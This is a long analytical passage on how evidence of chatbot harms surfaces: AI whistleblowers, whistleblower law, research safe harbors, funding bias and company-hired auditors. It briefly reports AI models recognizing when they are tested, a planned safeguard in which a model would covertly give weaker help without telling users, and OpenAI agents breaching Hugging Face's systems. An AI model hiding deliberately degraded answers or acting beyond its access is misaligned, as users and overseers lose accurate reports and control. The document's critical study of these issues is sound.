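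The known cases of employees speaking out are not a random sample, because they exclude complaints that never surfaced. Suppose 200 employees complain to their managers. The companies quietly fix 60 of the problems, 120 complaints change nothing, and 20 people take theirs to a regulator or a journalist. Fourteen of those 20 get no attention, while six make the news and force a change. Someone working from news stories would find six cases, all successful, even though only 30% of the employees who went outside the company succeeded. They would also miss the 60 quiet fixes and so underestimate how much good internal complaints can do.

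The anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's summary attributes six of the 16 to OpenAI and five to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but its list contains seven and six. Only four are about harmful chatbot output or a policy that allowed it. A fifth is an allegation that Trump administration officials used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to monitor federal workers, which the Environmental Protection Agency denied. Most of the rest concern matters such as slow progress on data centers, military contracts and the departure of xAI's founders. Some of the sources were Pentagon officials or leaders of non-profits that OpenAI had subpoenaed, rather than company employees. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

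Among the cases about users, the best evidence comes from many witnesses or a document. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users asking Grok for child sexual abuse material and Grok sometimes producing it. An account from that many people is much harder to dismiss than an account from one. In 2024, xAI filed no reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material, while other companies filed 67,000 AI-related reports. xAI's lack of reports fits the workers' account, though it doesn't establish how much of this material Grok produced.

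A Meta employee leaked a 200-page policy that allowed chatbots to have "romantic" or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. The policy is excellent evidence of what Meta permitted, but researchers could learn how many children had such conversations only from chat logs.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent months testing Copilot Designer, an image generator that used a version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found that it could add disturbing content to images requested with harmless prompts. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualized image of a woman.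 Windows Central lists other results, including demons about to eat an infant and Darth Vader standing next to mutilated children.

Jones tried almost every route available to him:

- In December 2023 he warned Microsoft, which advised him to tell OpenAI. He did so, and also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. A manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete the post, and he reluctantly complied.
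- In January 2024 he raised his concerns publicly and alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his earlier warning, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.
- In February he met US Senate staff. He also took his concerns to the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters.
- On March 6 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC. He complained that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool and, WHDH reports, that it was marketing the tool as safe for children despite known risks.

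Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to say more.

Outsiders could check Jones's main claim because anyone could use the product. CNBC tried it and got similar images. Jones also said that ChatGPT, which used the same OpenAI model, had safeguards that already dealt with many of the problems. If so, Microsoft could have fixed those problems without a scientific breakthrough.

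Reporters couldn't check how often ordinary users saw such images. Someone who entered "car accident" 200 times could estimate the rate for that prompt, but only Microsoft knew what its customers were typing. Reporters also couldn't easily confirm what the company's lawyers had said. In O'Brien's account, Jones described what the tool produced but didn't identify anyone it had hurt, so his evidence showed a serious flaw rather than a confirmed harm.

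According to AIWI, Microsoft never took the tool off the market but updated some safety features, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. Microsoft might have made the changes anyway, though the order of events suggests that publicity helped. As of March 2026, AIWI listed Jones as still working at Microsoft.

An ordinary customer could have discovered the images. As an employee, Jones could also describe when Microsoft learned of them and how it responded. That account would matter a great deal to a regulator or a court, but it was also the part that outsiders had the most trouble verifying.

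### Seeing harm and predicting danger

Two resignations in the fall of 2026 attracted far more attention than Jones's letters but provided much less evidence of harm to users. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing toward self-improving AI that could kill everyone.

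The next day Coxon acknowledged to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He described some things he had seen, such as AI models that recognize when researchers are testing them, but his central claim was a forecast. In November he was still arguing for slower development, at a Stanford event covered by Grayson (2026) in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

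David Robinson's case is less clear-cut. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October and explained why in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

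Robinson also cited a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The public record of the breach doesn't depend on him. He adds an explanation, that OpenAI works by trial and error and so "guarantees periodic failures", and a prediction that the failures will get bigger. Because he wrote 12 safety reports, he is well placed to judge how carefully the company prepared them, but his job gives him less of an advantage in predicting how bad the next failure will be.

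| Claim | What kind of claim it is | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: "car accident" could produce a sexualized woman | A flaw he saw | Enter the prompt many times |
| Jones: Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete a post | Something his manager told him | Obtain the messages or question the manager |
| Robinson: OpenAI is not taking enough care | A judgment from experience | Compare test records with launch dates and ask his colleagues |
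| Coxon: racing forces companies to cut corners | A forecast about their conduct | Look for safety steps that companies have skipped |

When 1,000 employees say they fear a catastrophe, they are making a forecast, which doesn't show that anyone has been hurt. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if they read the same papers and talk to one another every day. The forecast can still be right, and a government may have good reason to act on it before anyone gets hurt.

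Even someone who sees a harm directly usually sees only part of it. An xAI worker who labels disturbing conversations can describe them but may not know how the company chose them, or that another team has already fixed the problem. An employee who has just lost a dispute with her manager may also remember events in her own favor, though people with grievances are often right about what caused them.

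Money can influence testimony in either direction. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Since he criticized both companies, those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, if anything. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that his forecast is accurate. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers online demanded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would be a sensible rule if it applied equally to employees who publicly defend their company.

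### Whether to stay or leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter asking employees of frontier AI companies to quit (*Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He says he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he asks his readers whether they are doing the same. He has an interest in their answer because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and is inviting them to join such efforts.

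Bengio concedes that employees have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many who stay also fear someone less conscientious would take their place. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He said this while still employed there, so staying doesn't always mean keeping quiet, at least about general fears.

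Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He argues that political support for slowing down is unlikely while the most advanced work remains "invisible to everyone outside the companies". But he will now need the companies' cooperation to see much of what he could see at Anthropic.

All of them argue mainly about catastrophe. For evidence of everyday harm, the choice between staying and leaving depends on what an employee can disclose in each position. Suppose she learns of four serious harms a year and can make 10% of them public while she stays. If she leaves after two years and reveals half of the eight she knows about, she adds four to the public record, and then has nothing new to tell. She would have to stay for ten years to add as many. If a safe legal channel let her disclose 30% while she kept her job, staying would overtake leaving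 in the fourth year. If she had signed a confidentiality agreement that she didn't dare break, leaving might add nothing.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a narrow channel for reporting concerns. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at advanced AI developers. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them, but these protections don't cover reports to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

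To be protected, the employee must also reasonably believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. A chatbot that drew thousands of people into delusion one at a time would not normally qualify. Neither would Jones's images, and the act might not have covered someone in his job.

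An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers more ordinary harms. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It would probably protect an employee who reported that a company was falsely advertising a chatbot as safe for children, but it might not protect one who reported that a legal product was making people ill.

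The European Union's Whistleblower Directive is much broader. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas including product safety, consumer protection and privacy, and it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself, from August 2026 under its original timetable. Whistleblowers can also go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or immediately if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. But they must report a breach of law rather than just a harm, and an engineer in San Francisco can't count on European protection.

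The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would cover employees and contractors and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety or health, even if the company had broken no law. Such a danger could include serious harm to consumers. AIWI's 2026 collection still describes the bill as proposed. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

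### How to tell whether protection works

If employees report more harm after a new law, it could mean either that they trust the law more or that products are doing more harm. An outside body could distinguish between these explanations by anonymously surveying staff at several companies about whether they had seen serious harm to users and whether they had reported it. If 100 out of 1,000 had seen such harm both before and after the law, but the number who reported it rose from 30 to 60, the law probably caused some of the increase.

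Researchers could also track what happens to people who report. If only 60% of whistleblowers were still employed at the company two years later, compared with 90% of colleagues in similar jobs, the protection would look very weak, however well drafted it was.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized totals of the reports it has reviewed. These totals would be most useful if they separated harm that has happened from danger that employees predict, and showed how many reports investigators confirmed, how many they rejected and how many led to a fix. The number rejected matters because nobody knows how often employees who raise an alarm are wrong.

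## Obstacles and biases in independent research

Independent researchers can publish without a company's approval, but most of them need an account with the company they study. Its terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run, and it can close the account at any time. Independent researchers also make errors, some of them biased in a predictable direction by who pays for the work, who volunteers for it and which results get attention.

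### How a company can stop a study

Chatbots are harder for outsiders to examine than search engines or social networks. Anyone can use a search engine without logging in, and outsiders can read public posts on a social network. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that the leading AI systems require an account and that nobody else can see the answers a user gets. The companies that make these systems therefore have unusual control over who studies them.

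Reid Southen, an artist, ran into that control when he tested the image generator Midjourney. He found it produced images very close to copyrighted ones, which he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refund, so the cost could soon reach hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Southen and Marcus published their findings anyway, in early 2024. Around the same time, Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

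That clause concerns infringement, not research, but a tester who asks for a copyrighted image to show that Midjourney will supply it can't be sure which of these the request counts as. Southen co-wrote the paper by Longpre and colleagues, so this account of the dispute comes from one side.

The paper also mentions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts over public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies acted unfairly. According to the paper, OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Nobody can count the studies that researchers didn't do out of fear, and Longpre and colleagues admit that their impressions come from people who went ahead with safety research, not from those who gave up the idea.

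Fear can also change what researchers study and share. They may test mild text prompts instead of disturbing images, or show their findings only to close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run themselves, so there is no account for Meta to close. Results from these models may be weak evidence about the chatbots that most people use.

A lawsuit is less likely than a ban but far more expensive. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access it gave them. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around a technical lock on copyrighted material. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, and few academics can afford to defend a lawsuit that would settle the question.

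### Company policies in 2024 and since

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024. Their results included the following, where "yes" means at least partly:

| Company | Had a program giving researchers access | Gave users reasons for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
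| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |

The access programs were a poor substitute for open testing. Companies chose who got in, often didn't notify rejected applicants, and seemed to favor people who already knew someone on staff.

Some companies had promised not to sue people who looked for security holes, such as a way into another user's account. These promises mostly didn't cover researchers who tested whether a chatbot would encourage self-harm. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI widened its promise to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere permitted adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise, as some of the same researchers explained in a blog post for the Knight First Amendment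 Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University.

In July 2023, many prominent AI companies told the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor. Stanford HAI still described progress on the companies' pledge as uneven in February 2025.

Parts of the 2024 comparison are now out of date. For example, Anthropic lets banned users appeal. It reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, receiving 398,000 appeals and reversing 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how researchers fared. If 100 of the appeals came from researchers, that would be about one in every 4,000, and reviewers would have to recognize them.

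Anthropic's *Usage Policy* invites people to report harmful answers by email or through buttons in the product. That suits someone who came across one by accident, but a researcher who needed 500 attempts to provoke one has more reason to worry about how the company will react.

HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws, has standard wording for a promise to protect "Good Faith AI Research". The promise covers work meant mainly to make an AI system or its users safer. Researchers may lose the protection if they demand payment before revealing a flaw, do unnecessary damage, or copy the system to build a competitor. A company can make this promise only for its own systems, so someone who tests a homework app built on another firm's model may need permission from both companies.

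Even a researcher with a secure account can be misled if the company secretly changes the answers she receives. Anthropic planned to have its Fable 5 model detect requests about building advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A tester who didn't know about such a safeguard could easily have mistaken deliberately poor answers for the best the model could do.

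### A safe harbor for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. It waives any terms of service that would forbid their work and, if someone else sues them, says publicly that they acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and restores any account it closed by mistake. It also agrees not to restrict a study because the results might hurt the company. Researchers need both commitments because a company that has promised not to sue them can still block their work by closing their accounts.

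In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. They would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The rule that researchers wait 90 days before publishing a flaw comes from computer security, where publishing before the company has fixed the flaw helps attackers. The rule makes less sense when a chatbot fails to direct suicidal teenagers to help, because parents could act on that information at once and attackers would gain little from it. For many everyday harms, the waiting period should therefore be much shorter.

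One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, regardless of what they claimed to be. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose it, and a court could check this afterward.

That is a good answer for lawsuits, because a judge has months to look at the evidence, but a much weaker one for account bans. A company has to decide within minutes whether to keep answering someone who is asking about nerve agents, and it can't take back an answer. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the difficult part. They suggest that universities and non-profits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data.

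Vetting would also create problems. A company could leave its harshest critics off the list of trusted organizations, and an artist like Southen might not belong to any organization on it. A fair and fast appeal would probably help people without an institution more than vetting would.

No company can protect a researcher from criminal charges. Asking an image generator for child sexual abuse material can be a crime even if the purpose is to test its safeguards, so outsiders can't test for one of the worst harms these systems cause without risking prosecution. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, a safe harbor for this kind of testing. The US Department of Justice set a partial precedent in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

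### The coalition's survey of its members

In October 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research announced the results of a survey of its members. Of the independent AI researchers surveyed, 72% said a lack of transparency from AI developers was a major barrier to their work. Of all the researchers surveyed, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse.

The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents, so readers can't tell how precise the figures are. With a random sample of 50 AI researchers, the margin of error on the 72% would be about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for a random sample of 500.

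But the respondents weren't a random sample. They had joined an organization that campaigns for access to company data, so most were probably dissatisfied with the access they had. On the other hand, the survey couldn't reach people who had already left the field because of threats or lack of data. Bo and colleagues surveyed researchers in AI safety and ethics, who reported that lack of time, money and participants had affected them most. The two surveys asked different questions, but someone who saw only the coalition's figures might overestimate how much of the problem companies could solve by giving researchers more access.

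The coalition's 2025 figures don't establish a trend either. Its report that year drew on interviews, surveys and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, according to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*. AoIR's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* lists some of the results: 60% faced barriers to essential data, 85% called funding their most significant challenge and nearly 70% reported threats to their safety or security. That last figure isn't comparable with the 55% from 2026, which counts people who thought their situation was deteriorating.

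### Subpoenas and visa threats

In its announcement, the coalition also says that big AI labs have sent aggressive subpoenas to small non-profits and that some researchers face deportation. It doesn't name the people or companies involved, but public records and news reports support much of what it describes.

In 2025, at least seven non-profits that had criticized OpenAI said the company had subpoenaed them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked Tyler Johnston, the only employee of a watchdog called The Midas Project, who had funded his group, when and how much, and demanded all its documents about OpenAI's structure.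 The group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before.

Johnston had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for a report about the company, and the documents that OpenAI demanded would have exposed them. Lawyers told him he didn't have to hand over everything. But when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A judge in the case also expressed concern about how much material OpenAI was seeking.

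OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, argued that one of the groups, Encode, had sided with Musk early on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That is a fair question to ask of people who present themselves as independent, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also asked Encode for all its communications about California's SB 53.

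These subpoenas are good evidence that criticizing an AI company can be expensive, but weaker evidence of retaliation against research on harm. Most of the recipients were advocacy groups, and OpenAI chose them because they opposed its restructuring. No recipient is known to have been subpoenaed for measuring ChatGPT's effects on its users.

The visa threat came from a US government policy that allowed officials to deny or revoke visas, and to detain or deport people, over work that the government regarded as censorship of Americans online. The coalition sued in March 2026. In July, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by singling out one set of views. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) quotes the ruling at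 length, though the institute represents the coalition. On November 4 the court confirmed that the suspension covers another paragraph of the policy, according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The policy authorized officials to investigate, as Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) explains, but didn't require them to deport anyone. The court thought the policy had a legitimate core concerning foreign officials who use state power to censor, according to a summary by the legal blog internetcases. The policy mainly endangered people who work on misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. A foreign psychiatrist who studies chatbot users might never have come to officials' attention, but she couldn't have been sure of that when deciding whether to speak to a reporter.

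### Who pays for outside research

Money can influence research even if nobody threatens the researchers. The best evidence comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies with other funding. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

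The figures from drug trials may not carry over to AI, because drug companies often design the trials they pay for, while a technology company may just give a university a grant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how grants can still bias the evidence through "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it and does not interfere with their work.

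For example, five laboratories run short experiments, which find harm 20% of the time, and another five follow people for years and find harm 60% of the time. Each laboratory publishes two papers a year, so 40% of the 20 papers find harm. If a company pays the first five enough to triple their output, they publish 30 papers and the others still publish ten. The share of papers that find harm then falls to 30%, although no laboratory has altered a result or changed its methods.

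Companies can also fund research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola has funded extensive work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern in technology, where Google, Facebook and Twitter supported studies of how to nudge users into sharing less misinformation. Such research can be accurate and useful, but it presents users' behavior, rather than the product, as the problem.

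Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured how much attention company-funded work receives. They analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used the acknowledgments to identify who had paid for them. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Big Tech had funded about 10% of all the papers, and public or non-profit bodies 51%. Combining these figures suggests that Big Tech paid for about 30% of the highly cited papers:

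(0.10 × 12%) / (0.10 × 12% + 0.51 × 4% + 0.39 × 2%) = 0.30

This doesn't mean the papers were biased, because companies may have picked the best researchers or given them computing power that others lacked. Gnewuch and Ruas counted citations rather than errors, and few of the papers would have concerned harm to users. Their database also had no match for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, so they replaced it with another. An earlier study they cite, which is closer to the subject, found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech.

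Other funders have preferences too. The coalition complains that as public funding shrinks, funders close to Silicon Valley are paying for research on distant catastrophes and AI sentience instead of manipulation, biased decisions and lost jobs. The coalition is also asking for donations, so it has an interest in where the money goes. A foundation that wants stricter rules for AI companies also has a reason to choose researchers who expect to find harm. Industrial selection would then favor findings of harm, again without anyone needing to cheat.

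### Rewards for alarming results

A researcher who finds that a popular chatbot endangers children may get headlines, invitations to testify and another grant, while one who finds no harm may struggle to publish. This makes false alarms more visible than they should be, especially if studies are small.

Suppose outsiders investigate 100 suspected harms, of which ten are real. Each study has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when there is no harm and, because the samples are small, only a 20% chance of detecting a real one. On average, the studies would detect two real harms and raise four or five false alarms, so about 70% of the alarming findings would be wrong. If the samples were large enough to detect 80% of real harms, that share would fall to 36%. With the small samples, a newspaper reader would hear about the six or seven alarming findings but not about the 93 or 94 studies that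 found no harm.

Small studies also exaggerate the harms they find. If the true effect equals the standard error, an estimate must be nearly twice the true effect to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even an honest researcher who reports a significant harm in that case will therefore overstate it.

Samples of volunteers, such as the 19 people in the Stanford-led chat-log study, can also make harm look more common than it is, because people who believe a chatbot hurt them have the most reason to take part.

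A dispute between The New York Times and OpenAI shows how an outside test can be accurate and still mislead. When the newspaper sued OpenAI over copyright, it presented examples of ChatGPT's underlying model reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its products and said it had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results. The Times replied that it had only used the products to look for evidence of copying.

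Both could be right about the outputs. If 100 striking examples had come from 20,000 attempts, they would prove that the model could reproduce articles, but only 0.5% of the time, even when someone was trying to make it do so. A litigant has no reason to emphasize the failed attempts, but an independent researcher should always report them.

### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Many independent researchers test a model through its API, which lets their own software send it prompts. Ordinary users talk to an app, which may add filters, hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats, so a dangerous answer from the API might never reach these users. API tests can also miss harms, since a model that answers one isolated question sensibly may behave much worse after weeks of intimate conversation.

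Independent researchers often can't tell which part of a closed system produced the result they see. When the system refuses a request, a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the app may have cut off the reply. Companies also update their models, so a result can be out of date before it is published. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous work often requires continued access to a version that doesn't change.

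Testing the app itself can still give incomplete results if researchers use only one kind of account. If the Youth AI Safety Institute had tested only new ChatGPT accounts, or only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, it would have reached a misleadingly simple conclusion about alerts to parents.

### How the news distorts incident databases

For an incident to enter a database built from news stories, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and tell a reporter, who then has to find it interesting. A death that leads to a lawsuit often meets all these conditions, but the case of a man who stops seeing his friends because he prefers his chatbot probably meets none. He may not think of it as harm, his friends can't see his chats, and no court or hospital has a record of it.

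The effect on a database can be enormous. In this invented example, the chance of coverage depends on how dramatic the harm is:

| Type of harm | Cases in a year | Chance that a case makes the news | Expected entries in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Hospital stay | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Lost sleep or damaged friendship | 200,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

Deaths make up almost a third of the database's entries but only one in 10,000 of the harms. The database still misses half of the deaths. A news-based collection can therefore greatly overrepresent a type of harm while undercounting it.

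Changes in news coverage can also produce a false trend. If a famous lawsuit made reporters twice as likely to cover each type of case, the number of entries would double even if chatbots caused no more harm than before.

Databases that rely on news stories can also include harms that AI didn't cause. Anyone who logged the first story about the teenage hiker in British Columbia would have recorded an AI incident, but he soon said that Claude wasn't to blame. Bad directions from a friend would hardly have made the news, so editors have an incentive to mention the chatbot even if its role was minor.

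Researchers could estimate what the news misses by comparing it with another source. If coroners' files contained 40 deaths in which a chatbot had played a part, and ten of those were in the news database, the database would cover about 25% of such deaths. Coroners would have to check for chatbot use consistently, though, and the comparison would not measure harms that coroners don't record, such as a man losing touch with his friends.

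### Telling honest error from bias

Bias is easier to detect from several wrong results than from one, because honest errors should sometimes make a product look too dangerous and sometimes too safe. If ten outside findings needed correction and the errors were equally likely to go either way, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more of them had exaggerated the harm. But companies have little reason to challenge a study that makes them look better than they deserve, so the errors that are discovered will more often be exaggerations even if outside researchers are fair. To test for bias, someone would need to recheck a random selection of studies, including the reassuring ones.

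Preregistration makes it harder to pick the most alarming result afterward. Before starting, a researcher publicly records which prompts she will use, how many times she will try each one, which accounts she will test and what will count as a dangerous answer. She can still run other tests if she labels their results as exploratory. But like a company, she could try 50 prompts in private and register only the five that worked. Independent researchers could reduce that risk by having a second team write some of the prompts.

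Sharing the data would let others look for mistakes. A researcher who tests a public product can usually release every prompt and answer, including the hundreds in which nothing went wrong, unless an answer would itself be dangerous. Patients' chats are too private to release, but she could let another team read them under a confidentiality agreement and score them without knowing her conclusions or which company made the chatbot.

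The same approach could test whether funding affects the results. Several teams, some funded by AI companies and some by the industry's critics, could separately analyze the same conversations. If their estimates of harm varied widely but did not depend on who funded them, the method would be unreliable, but the researchers would probably be honest. If the company-funded teams consistently found less harm than the others, at least one group would be biased, and a team with no stake in the outcome would have to read the conversations to find out which.

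## Whether auditors let in by a company can stay independent

A team with no stake in the outcome can read a company's conversations only if the company lets it in, usually on the company's terms. The same problem affects audits, in which an outside body checks a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria. Auditors can see far more than a researcher with an ordinary account, but they may depend on the company for money, cooperation or permission to publish.

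Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been creating roles for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a company with some access to its staff and internal systems. These assessors have published little so far, but it is already clear from the arguments over their terms where their independence is most at risk.

### How each part of an audit can go wrong

A company can influence an audit at several points without asking anyone to lie:

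| Part of the audit | How it can spoil the result |
|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks the most lenient of several honest auditors |
| Payment | An auditor who wants next year's contract softens this year's report |
| Scope | The auditor examines only what the company expects to pass |
| Records and staff | The company chooses which files the auditor reads and which employees can talk |
| Publication | The company cuts the evidence that readers would need to judge the conclusion |
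| Follow-up | A bad finding has no consequences |

A company's choice of auditor can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Five auditors who differ in skill and strictness might find two, four, six, eight and ten serious problems in the same company. A regulator that picked one at random would get six findings on average, but a company that knew their reputations could hire the one who would find two.

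Payment threatens an auditor's independence mostly because the auditor wants to be hired again. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a company, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, that report would cost the auditor an expected $800,000 in the next year alone. A non-profit that charges nothing avoids this financial pressure, but it may still want the company to invite it back.

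The type of evidence also matters. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Documents that staff wrote before they knew of a review are usually the best evidence, because staff didn't write them to impress the reviewer. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, so readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

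### The promises of September 2026

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its competitors followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

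Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. The two companies also seemed to agree on publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

OpenAI then set out four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor makes it public. This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it also lets a company announce a problem and its solution on the same day, as OpenAI did with its estimates of users in distress.

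*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, the non-profit Amodei had named as an example, has too few staff, too many personal ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research center it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

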